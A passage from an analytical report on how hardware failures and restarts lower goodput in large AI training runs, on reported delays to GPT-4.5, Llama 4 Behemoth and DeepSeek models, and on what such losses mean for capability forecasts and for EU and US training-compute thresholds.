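The shortage of data could have delayed the model even if the cluster worked well. According to the Journal, OpenAI hired software engineers and mathematicians to write new code and solve problems for Orion to learn from. At the usual three quarters of a word per token, a thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would produce about 6.7 million tokens a day, or a billion in five months. GPT-4's training used an estimated 13 trillion.

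Accounts differ on whether the finished model fell short of what OpenAI had intended. Two former employees told Kahn (2025, *The $19.6 billion pivot*) that Orion was originally supposed to be GPT-5. If so, OpenAI scaled back its ambitions and gave the model a lower version number. But the team said in the 2025 discussion that each whole number in the GPT series stands for about a hundredfold increase, so a tenfold increase corresponds to half a number. Chen likewise told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 fitted the company's predictions and that OpenAI was seeing the same returns to scale as before.

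Both accounts could be true. The Journal wrote that executives would decide largely on gut feeling whether a model deserved the name GPT-5, so staff could have expected a name that the numbers later did not justify. The former employees had no obvious reason to defend the model, whereas Chen was speaking on the day of its release. But the size of the increase fits OpenAI's naming rule, and the two former employees' claim is only about a label.

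Chen did attribute part of the long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to work on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier blamed GPT-5's delay on the release of o1, the first of these models, according to TechSpot. In a Reddit Q&A, Altman said that OpenAI could not release as many things in parallel as it wanted and had to make hard decisions about how to use its computing power.

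Only some of the leaked release dates were accurate. In October 2024 the Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release Orion by December, a report Altman dismissed as "random fantasy". OpenAI then confirmed that it would not launch the model that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024). One of Bloomberg's sources correctly said in November that a release was unlikely before early 2025.

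Company engineers and anonymous sources probably exaggerate different causes of delay. Engineers speaking for a company can talk freely about bugs and crashes they overcame, but less freely about a model that fell short. People who speak anonymously to reporters often know how management judged a model but may know little about how long the cluster stood idle. The team's discussion is therefore better evidence about technical failures, while the leaks are better evidence that at least some staff were disappointed.

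Other companies had similar trouble at the time. One person told Bloomberg that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but not by as much as its size and cost should have produced. Anthropic removed references to the model from its website, which a spokesperson described as a marketing decision. Three people said Google's next Gemini model was also below internal expectations, although Google said it was pleased with its progress. If the account of Claude 3.5 Opus is accurate, better hardware would not have led to an earlier release.

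### Llama 4 Behemoth

Behemoth was the largest model in Meta's Llama 4 family. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) gives its size as 288 billion active parameters, about 12 times Beam's.

Meta's original internal plan was to release Behemoth in April 2025, at its first AI conference for developers, according to the Journal article reprinted as Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models shortly before the event and moved Behemoth to June. By mid-May the expected date was "fall or later". *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Meta had still not released the model by the end of autumn 2025.

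The Journal's unnamed sources said engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Some staff doubted it was enough of an advance on earlier Llama models to justify releasing it. The delay was therefore partly a decision about release, and a company with lower standards, or without a reputation for strong open models to protect, might have released the same model in June.

The smaller Llama 4 models had also been delayed. MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025) summarises a report in The Information that attributed repeated delays to weak benchmark scores and a fear of falling behind OpenAI's models. The sources were again anonymous, but two news organisations independently reported the same kind of problem in the Llama 4 family.

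Failures may have contributed indirectly to Behemoth's delay. According to Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ*, the Journal also reported that training challenges had hobbled the model's performance. Those challenges could include loss spikes, poorly chosen settings and software bugs. All of these would lower the model's quality, but only some would also cause lost time.

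The Journal's sources said engineers could already test Behemoth and found it inadequate, which suggests that quality was the main problem. Ordinary restarts are an unlikely explanation for the delay if Behemoth trained on a cluster as reliable as Meta's 32,000-GPU one, where recovery took 3–5% of the time. A three-month run would then have lost three to five days, but the wait from April to September alone was about five months. On 100,000 GPUs without its newer recovery method, Meta expected a run to be productive only 44% of the time. At that rate, 90 days of work would take about 205 days, so interruptions alone could explain a delay of nearly four months.

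Meta used the unreleased Behemoth to teach other models through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. A developer can therefore benefit from a training run long before it releases the model, or without ever releasing it.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepSeek's delay has the clearest link to failed training. After it released R1 in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in Olcott and Wu's August 2025 Financial Times article, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

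The reported problems were the main reason the launch slipped from May, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), an Investing.com summary of the article. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend chips for inference, or running a finished model to answer users. Inference is easier on unreliable hardware because each answer needs only a small group of chips, so a fault affects only the requests that group is handling.

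SemiWiki's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*, a forum summary of the same report, lists three weaknesses of the Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's. Each would harm training in a different way:

| Reported weakness | Likely effect on a training run |
|---|---|
| Less stable chips | More stops, each of which holds up the whole cluster |
| Slower links between chips | Longer steps, because chips exchange results many times in each one |
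| Weaker software | More bugs, and more work for engineers to find them |

Slower links lengthen a run, so they could explain a failure to finish only if the run became too slow to be worth continuing. Instability can stop a run from finishing if the job keeps failing before its next checkpoint. Software faults could also do this, for example by repeatedly making the loss diverge.

DeepSeek's main problem was thus interruptions in the broad sense, though its choice of chips exposed it to them. The supply of Nvidia chips was also uncertain, because US export rules limited what Nvidia could sell in China and Beijing had just warned Chinese companies against buying the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). For a developer in that position, a shortage of suitable chips has much the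 same effect as a cluster that arrives late.

The account relies on three unnamed people, but it is more specific than the reports on Orion and Behemoth because it identifies the hardware and the stage at which the work failed. The switch back to Nvidia also fits a failed run better than a disappointing model.

A week after the Financial Times report, DeepSeek released V3.1, a model optimised for Chinese chips (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). Optimising a model for a chip does not require training it on that chip, so the release doesn't contradict the report. DeepSeek still managed to release a new model within about three months of the date it had reportedly missed. The much larger DeepSeek-V4 followed in 2026.

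## What overruns mean for forecasts of AI capabilities

Interruptions explain only part of the delays to GPT-4.5, Behemoth and DeepSeek's models, but they could slow the whole field if every large run loses time to them. Many forecasts of AI capabilities start from the growth in training computation, because models trained with more FLOP have usually been more capable. Goodput affects how many FLOP a cluster can put into a finished model by a given date.

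### From FLOP to calendar time

The calendar time of a run depends on its size and on four properties of the cluster and the job:

calendar time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × goodput)

Beam's published figures allow a check. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, its pretraining needed about 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It ran on 6,144 chips with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, at an average utilisation of 18% and a goodput of 77%:

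3.34 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.18 × 0.77) ≈ 1.74 million seconds ≈ 20.2 days

The run took 21.9 days, so the formula underestimates its length by 8%. A forecaster who used Beam's steady utilisation of 21% would get only 17.3 days, because the 21% excludes the slow running after restarts.

For a run that needs 90 uninterrupted days, goodput has these effects:

| Goodput | Example | Calendar days | Overrun |
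|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Meta's 32,000-GPU job, at the low end | 95 | 5 days |
| 77% | Beam | 117 | 27 days |
| 44% | Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 205 | 115 days |

The terms in the formula multiply, so a change in utilisation matters as much as the same proportional change in goodput. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection cut the time per step by 10% by replacing a routine that rescales numbers between layers, which saves as much calendar time as raising goodput from 77% to about 86%. When Beam moved on to longer texts, its median utilisation was 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with up to 512,000. The fall from 21% to 7.7% slows the work more than a fall in goodput from 100% to 44% would.

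### The documented runs side by side

| Run | Chips | Goodput or nearest equivalent | Interruptions per 1,000 GPUs a day | Basis of the goodput figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 52–59% | 1.8 | Estimate from the FLOP count and the length of the run |
| Beam | 6,144 | 77% | 0.8 | Reflection's figure for the whole run |
| ByteDance's dense model | 9,600 | At most 97% | 0.2 | ByteDance's best effective training time |
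| Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384 | Over 90% | 0.5 | Meta's effective training time |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 95–97% | 0.3 | Meta's effective training time |
| Meta's projection | 100,000 | 44% | 0.8 | Calculation from 10 minutes lost in every 18 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, and the 44% does not come from an actual run. OPT-175B's interruptions include only hardware restarts, most of which are inferred. Beam's 77% would be about 83% if it excluded the time the cluster spent on other work. Beam's figure also counts repeated steps as lost, which Meta's 95–97% may not.

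A modern GPU does far more arithmetic between failures than the GPUs that trained OPT-175B, but a failure rate per GPU does not show this. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training was interrupted at least 330 times per 10²⁴ FLOP for OPT-175B, 31 times for Beam and about 15 times for Llama 3. The rate per FLOP is more useful for forecasting because doubling the number of chips doubles how often they fail but halves the length of the run, so the expected number of interruptions in a run of a given size stays the same.

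The smallest cluster in the table had the lowest goodput, and the 32,000-GPU cluster did about as well as any, so engineering seems to have mattered more than scale up to that size. Google's 93.4% goodput for Gemini 2.5, which trained on several groups of 8,960 chips, suggests that this may also hold for somewhat larger clusters.

### Converting lost goodput into months

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its update of 5 November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. Growth this fast makes it possible to express a loss of goodput as time. A developer that has to finish by a fixed date and runs at 77% goodput ends up with 77% of the FLOP it could have had. The trend reached that amount a little earlier:

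months behind the trend = 12 × ln(1 ÷ goodput) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At fivefold growth, 77% goodput gives 12 × 0.261 ÷ 1.609, or 1.9 months. Using either end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold, changes the answer only slightly.

| Goodput | Months behind at 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
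| 80% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 77% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 44% | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The developer could instead let the run continue until it has performed all its planned FLOP. For the 90-day run at 77% goodput, that takes 27 extra days, less than half of the 1.9 months. Extending loses less time because a fourth month adds a third to the computation of a three-month run, while the trend grows by 14% in a month. This advantage shrinks as runs get longer, and at 77% goodput it disappears for a run that needs about six and a half uninterrupted months. Extending a run also uses its chips for longer, which may delay the next run.

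Low goodput probably delays capabilities by less than the table suggests, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and goodput has no effect on those gains. If they amounted to a threefold improvement each year, effective computation would grow fifteenfold a year, and the delay would be 1.2 months at 77% goodput and 3.6 months at 44%.

### Why past overruns don't shift a forecast

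Epoch AI's trend already reflects lost training time because it comes from models that developers trained on clusters that broke down. When a run lost time, its model entered the data with a later date or less computation. Extrapolating the trend and then adding two months because runs like Beam lose 23% of their time would count the delay twice.

Only a change in goodput moves the forecast:

shift in months = 12 × ln(old goodput ÷ new goodput) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

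If frontier runs have typically had 90% goodput and the next generation has 77%, forecasts should shift 1.2 months later. A fall from 90% to 44% would shift them 5.3 months later. The typical goodput of past runs is hard to estimate because most developers of frontier models publish no goodput figures.

Rising goodput may also have contributed to the trend in the past. It went from 52–59% for OPT-175B to over 90% for Llama 3, a factor of at least 1.5 to 1.7 in about two years. Even if both runs were typical of their time, this was a small part of the total, since fivefold annual growth over two years is a factor of 25. OPT-175B's goodput was probably lower than most, because a small team trained it on a rented cluster. Little room for improvement remains, since going from 96% to 100% gains a developer only 0.3 months of progress at fivefold annual growth.

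### If goodput falls as clusters grow

Epoch AI attributes the growth in training computation to more chips, longer runs and better chips. Adding chips also makes interruptions more frequent. At the 44% goodput Meta projects, 100,000 GPUs would do the work of 44,000 uninterrupted ones, while 32,000 GPUs at 96% would do the work of about 31,000. A developer would therefore get about 43% more useful work from three times as many chips. The larger cluster would still finish sooner, taking 205 days for a job that would take the smaller one about 293.

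A fall in goodput slows the growth of training computation only while goodput is falling. A fall from 96% to 44% delays the trend by 5.8 months, and if goodput then stays at 44%, computation resumes growing fivefold a year from a lower level. If that fall took two years, training computation would grow 3.4-fold a year in that period, doubling every 6.8 months instead of every 5.2. A fall from 96% to 80% over two years would leave growth at about 4.6-fold a year and delay the trend by 1.4 months.

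The smaller fall seems more likely, because a developer facing the larger one would have good reason to adopt a method that keeps most of the chips working, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. Meta calculated 80% goodput for its own version. Salpekar and colleagues note that developers trained models after Llama 3 on 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs. Any of those runs that produced a frontier model is already part of the trend, whatever its goodput.

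Faster chips could make runs stop less often, because a developer needs fewer of them. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Epoch AI. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a run on 1.5 million actual H100s would stop every 3.3 minutes. A run on chips 2.5 times as fast would need only 600,000 of them and would stop every 8.3 minutes. But the full gain depends on the faster chips failing no more often. Beam's newer GPUs had nearly three times as many interruptions per GPU-hour as Meta's, and a difference that large would cancel the gain.

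Developers have also been making runs longer, which helps absorb lost time. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that to stop making economic sense. A nine-month run at 77% goodput contains 6.9 months of training that is kept, while one at 44% contains only about four. Once runs can't get longer, a fall in goodput will reduce the computation that goes into the finished model.

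If training runs stopped getting longer, that would matter more than most changes in goodput. Training computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, assuming the other sources of growth continued at the same pace. Each year of slower growth would put developers another 2.5 months behind the old trend, while a fall from perfect goodput to 77% would cause a one-time delay of 1.9 months.

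### Whether forecasts include run delays

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a fictional leading company whose AI systems take over AI research. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) calculates the compute behind the scenario. Its table of training runs lists each run's dates, the world's stock of chips, the company's share and the resulting FLOP, but has no term for failures or restarts. Dean converts chips into FLOP using a flat utilisation of 30% in his compute budget and 40% in another projection.

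The lower figure leaves room for interruptions, whether or not Dean intended it, because 40% utilisation multiplied by 75% goodput is 30%. In the scenario, the company trains its second model, Agent-1, with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026, on chips equivalent to about 650,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, this takes about 232 of the 243 available days if goodput is 77%, but 406 days if goodput is 44%, which makes the run more than five months late.

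Under Dean's forecast of how the company will use its chips, this exposure shrinks over time. Pretraining, the usual kind of synchronous run, falls from half of the training computation in 2025 to at most 10% in 2027, when Dean expects no large pretraining runs. The rest goes to post-training. Post-training by reinforcement learning is easier to keep running, as Beam showed.

The later updates focus on other reasons for fast or slow progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. Computation was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The forecasters' best guess was that no run had used more computation than GPT-4.5's, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little. Forecasters who can't establish a run's size are unlikely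 to know how many days it lost.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) came closer to modelling the problem. Its model now simulates the leading AI system's training run, since a software improvement takes effect only after a company has trained a model with it. This slows the predicted acceleration somewhat. A goodput term would fit naturally in this simulation, but the update doesn't mention failures or restarts, and it gives dates on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

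The omission may not matter much for their method. They estimate the date of a fully automated coder in three ways: from how much AI speeds up programmers, from the revenue of AI companies, and from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. All three trends track the performance of models that developers had already trained, so they already include the effects of ordinary interruptions, as Epoch AI's trend does. A fall in goodput would affect these trends only after it had slowed the arrival of new models.

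Forecasters' dates also move by much more than a typical overrun. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave only a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They changed their forecasts because METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

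A two-month correction is too small to notice among revisions of this size, but a six-month one would be noticeable because the forecast date is now so close. If a company needed one more very large synchronous run to reach the milestone, and goodput fell to 44%, an expected date of mid-2027 could easily move to the end of that year.

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It considered four constraints: electricity, chip production, training data and the delay in sending signals between chips. It analysed hardware failures in a separate article. The projection assumes 40% utilisation and runs of two to nine months, although Epoch AI acknowledges in an appendix that utilisation gets worse with scale.

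One example in Epoch AI's projection is a six-month run on 16 million GPUs. At 77% goodput it would take 7.8 months, which is within the projection's range, but at 44% it would take 13.6 months. If each GPU ran for 50,000 hours between failures, the rate Epoch AI uses in its failure analysis, a GPU would fail every 11 seconds. No cluster could restart completely each time, so the projection depends on methods that keep training going through failures. In Google's simulations, Decoupled DiLoCo reached 80–86% goodput with a failure every 13 seconds. At the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI assumed, that loss of goodput would delay reaching a given amount of compute by 1.3 to 1.9 months.

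This loss is small compared with the other uncertainties. Epoch AI estimates that chip production in 2030 could support a training run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a 50-fold range. Even 44% goodput reduces computation by a factor of only 2.3. Leaving out failures was reasonable in a projection this uncertain, provided that the methods for handling them work at full scale.

### Final runs and the rest of research

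A company's final training runs use only a small part of its research computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Research computing budget | Share spent on final runs | Share lost if those runs had 77% goodput | Share lost at 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
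| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 5.2% | 12.7% |

The last two columns show the share spent on final runs multiplied by the share of time those runs would lose. Denain and Wu's estimates are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. But even a badly interrupted final run would waste only a modest share of a company's research computing.

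Experiments can continue on other chips during an overrun, but a company can't release a model until that model's training finishes. If a final run takes 27 days longer than planned, the release can slip by up to 27 days, even though the company has lost only 2% of its research computing. The delay may be shorter if the company is also waiting for something else, such as post-training data or safety tests.

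The final run's small share of spending also understates how much work is exposed to failures. The other 77–90% of the money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Some of those experiments are themselves large runs, such as OpenAI's trial runs for GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu add that research jobs generally use their GPUs less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Better recovery tools could therefore speed up research as well as the final run.

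AI systems already do some of this work. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks it gave them that involved monitoring training runs. Across all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimated that they completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

Such agents can help most with problems that ordinary software doesn't solve. K2-Horizon's monitor resumed more than forty times from the same bad checkpoint, and at Meta the search for a chip silently corrupting numbers sometimes took days. An agent that recognised either problem within an hour would save far more time than one that watched routine restarts, which software already handles. A success rate of 79% is useful for this if the agent hands the other cases to an engineer, but much less useful if it misses them, because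 one unnoticed fault can ruin every later checkpoint.

The possible gain from higher goodput is limited, however. Reflection's fixes raised Beam's goodput from 73.2% to 92.3%, equivalent to about 1.7 months of trend. For a run that already has 96%, even perfect monitoring would gain only 0.3 months. Monitoring agents would therefore affect forecasts mainly by freeing engineers to do other research, an effect that the AI Futures Project already tries to estimate in its models through the speed-up in coding.

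## How compute thresholds count an interrupted run

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use training FLOP to help decide which developers must follow extra safety rules. An interrupted run occupies its chips for longer than the finished model needed and performs some FLOP whose results the developer discards. Whether the rules apply can therefore depend on which FLOP are included and how the developer estimates them. For Beam's pretraining, plausible-looking estimates fall both above and below the EU's threshold, though restarts cause only a small part of the difference between them.

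### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act classes a model with such capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, as a systemic risk. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

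The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but left everything already in force in place, so the 10²⁵ threshold still applies. On 2 August the EU's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

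The US figure is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, uses the same figure to define a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses it. Beam's pretraining would have had to be about 30 times larger to reach this threshold.

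### Which steps count in the EU

The EU's counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes computation that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters.

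The annex doesn't mention restarts or rollbacks, but it covers several related cases that give a fairly clear idea of how the general rule would apply.

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steps kept in the final model | Yes | They updated its parameters |
| Steps lost in a restart or rollback | Probably not | They left nothing in the final model |
| An abandoned run, followed by a fresh start | No | It contributed only lessons for the engineers |
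| An abandoned run whose parameters start the next one | Yes | The new model inherits the earlier training |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | Yes | It improves the model before release |
| Making private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes | The developer needed all the samples to pick the best |
| Testing the finished model | No | It measures capabilities without improving them |
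| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | The Commission excludes it by name |

A lost training step updated parameters, but only in a version of the model that no longer exists. Without the chip failure or loss spike, the developer would have ended up with much the same model. Lost steps therefore seem to fall outside the general rule.

However, the Commission's treatment of synthetic data, which is training data that a model generates, supports counting discarded steps. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Most rollbacks are different because nobody chooses between the original steps and their replacements. But replaying the same stretch many times and keeping the attempt without a loss spike, as the K2-Horizon team did, is closer to generating samples and selecting the best.

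Whether discarded steps count matters only for a model very close to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If a run discards one step for every ten it keeps, counting the discarded steps changes whether it reaches the threshold only if the kept steps used between 9.1 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission also accepts any estimation method that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A 10% difference in the step count would usually fall within that margin.

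Abandoned runs can involve far more computation. OPT-175B's month of false starts wouldn't count, and neither would most of OpenAI's trial runs for GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI reused their parameters. The Commission defines a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run, which may follow smaller experimental ones. By contrast, both training phases of K2-Horizon's flagship count, because the second started from the parameters of the first.

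*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reaches similar conclusions about discarded work. It recommends counting only the final run and leaving out experimental branches, because those mostly advance the field rather than a particular model. It would also exclude any computation whose output never feeds into an update of the released model. That exclusion would cover rolled-back steps, although the study doesn't discuss rollbacks.

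### What the US laws leave open

Under SB 53, the count includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law has no rule for repeated steps, discarded branches or abandoned runs, and no method for estimating the total. The RAISE Act does not address these points either.

Read literally, California's SB 53 counts all the computing power a training run used, so steps that the developer repeated would count there even if they don't count in the EU. A separate run that the developer abandoned would seem to fall outside the total. But SB 53 also applies to a developer that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could come under the law because of a run that fails before it reaches that number.

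### Two ways to estimate FLOP

A developer can estimate FLOP from the chips or from the model. The European Commission gives a formula for each. The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second and U their average utilisation. The formula has no separate term for goodput. If U is averaged over the whole period, including idle time, it already accounts for stops. If U is averaged only over the time when training steps were running, the formula counts idle time as if the chips had been working.

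The formula based on the model is the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the number of FLOP per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. If D includes only tokens from the training steps that were kept, the formula ignores restarts, which fits the general rule. It also ignores the compute used to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues found that this omission makes little difference for most models. For Llama 3 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

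The Commission's short formula counts all of a model's parameters because it is meant for dense models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only those active parameters.

One paper compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough data, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. The geometric mean would typically differ from either figure by a factor of about 1.2. The Commission instead lets developers choose either method.

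### Beam's pretraining, estimated both ways

Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The model-based estimate is:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold. The hardware estimate starts with 6,144 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 21.9 days:

6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 1.89 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

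That is well above the threshold, but no run comes near peak speed. Multiplying by Beam's average utilisation of 18% gives 4.7 × 10²⁴, and multiplying by its goodput of 77% as well gives 3.6 × 10²⁴. The table also includes two mistakes that an outsider could easily make.

| Estimate of Beam's pretraining | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| From the model, with active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
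| From the model, with all 501.3 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| From the chips, at peak speed | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| From the chips, at 50% utilisation | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| From the chips, at 18% utilisation | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| From the chips, at 18% utilisation and 77% goodput | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

In its worked examples, the European Commission multiplies the GPU-hours that developers published for two small models by 50% of the chips' peak speed. It makes no allowance for restarts. The same calculation would put Beam's pretraining over the threshold.

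The estimate at peak speed is 7.8 times the one based on the model. This gap breaks down into:

7.8 ≈ 5.6 (utilisation) × 1.3 (goodput) × 1.08 (unexplained)

Utilisation therefore accounts for most of the gap. The factor of 1.3 overstates the effect of restarts, because part of the lost goodput came from the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. But slow running after each restart also lowered the utilisation figure, which would otherwise have been 21%. Counting that slow running, interruptions and other work explain a factor of about 1.5.

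Only the repeated steps in Beam's lost time added training FLOP. For much of that time, the chips were idle or busy with something else. Repeated steps and long stoppages together took about 2.6 days, compared with 16.9 days of kept steps, so the repeated work was at most about 15% of the kept work. If a regulator counted all of it, the total would rise to at most about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The close match between 3.3 and 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP shows that the published figures are consistent with one another. It doesn't independently confirm them, because Reflection had to count the model's FLOP to calculate the 18%. That would take a measurement that doesn't rely on the FLOP count, such as the electricity the chips used.

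### How much post-training adds

A model that finishes pretraining below the threshold can cross it later. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run, even after release, as part of the same model. Compute from Beam's later stages therefore counts too, and is harder to estimate than its pretraining compute.

Midtraining, the stage that taught Beam to handle long texts, probably used relatively little compute. If it ran on the same 6,144 chips, it used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on its published hours, utilisation and goodput. That brings the total to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

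Reinforcement learning is the main uncertainty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives roughly 10,500 chips for this stage. At peak speed, they could have performed 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four weeks, so an average of 11% of peak would have taken Beam's total past 10²⁵ FLOP. But most of the chips were generating attempts one word fragment at a time, which uses their arithmetic units much less fully than training does.

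A calculation from the number of attempts gives a better idea. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another six. If Beam trained on all 100 million or so of its attempts, each token in the average attempt would add:

8 × 23.4 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

To reach 10²⁵, the average attempt would have had to be about 330,000 tokens long. Some long coding tasks may run to that length, but it is an implausible average for a mixture that also included mathematics and science questions. Beam probably stayed below the EU threshold, though the margin depends on several things besides the length of the attempts:

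- Rereading: an agent that uses tools takes many turns, and processing the earlier text again at each turn adds FLOP.
- Judging: other models scored some of the work. The Commission leaves out the computation used to train such helper models but doesn't clearly address the computation they use while running.
- Merging: Reflection trained specialised versions of Beam and combined them through distillation. The Commission leaves out the training of a parent model used in distillation, but includes training that the final model inherits through its parameters.
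- Lost attempts: some finished attempts disappeared when machines failed. The Commission counts discarded synthetic data, but its reason, that the developer needed every sample to choose the best, doesn't apply to an attempt lost in a crash.

Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose one move in a practice game and about 10¹¹ to learn from that move. They would count both, because the practice games depended on the model's state at the time and were of little use for training any other model.

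### When the developer has to notify

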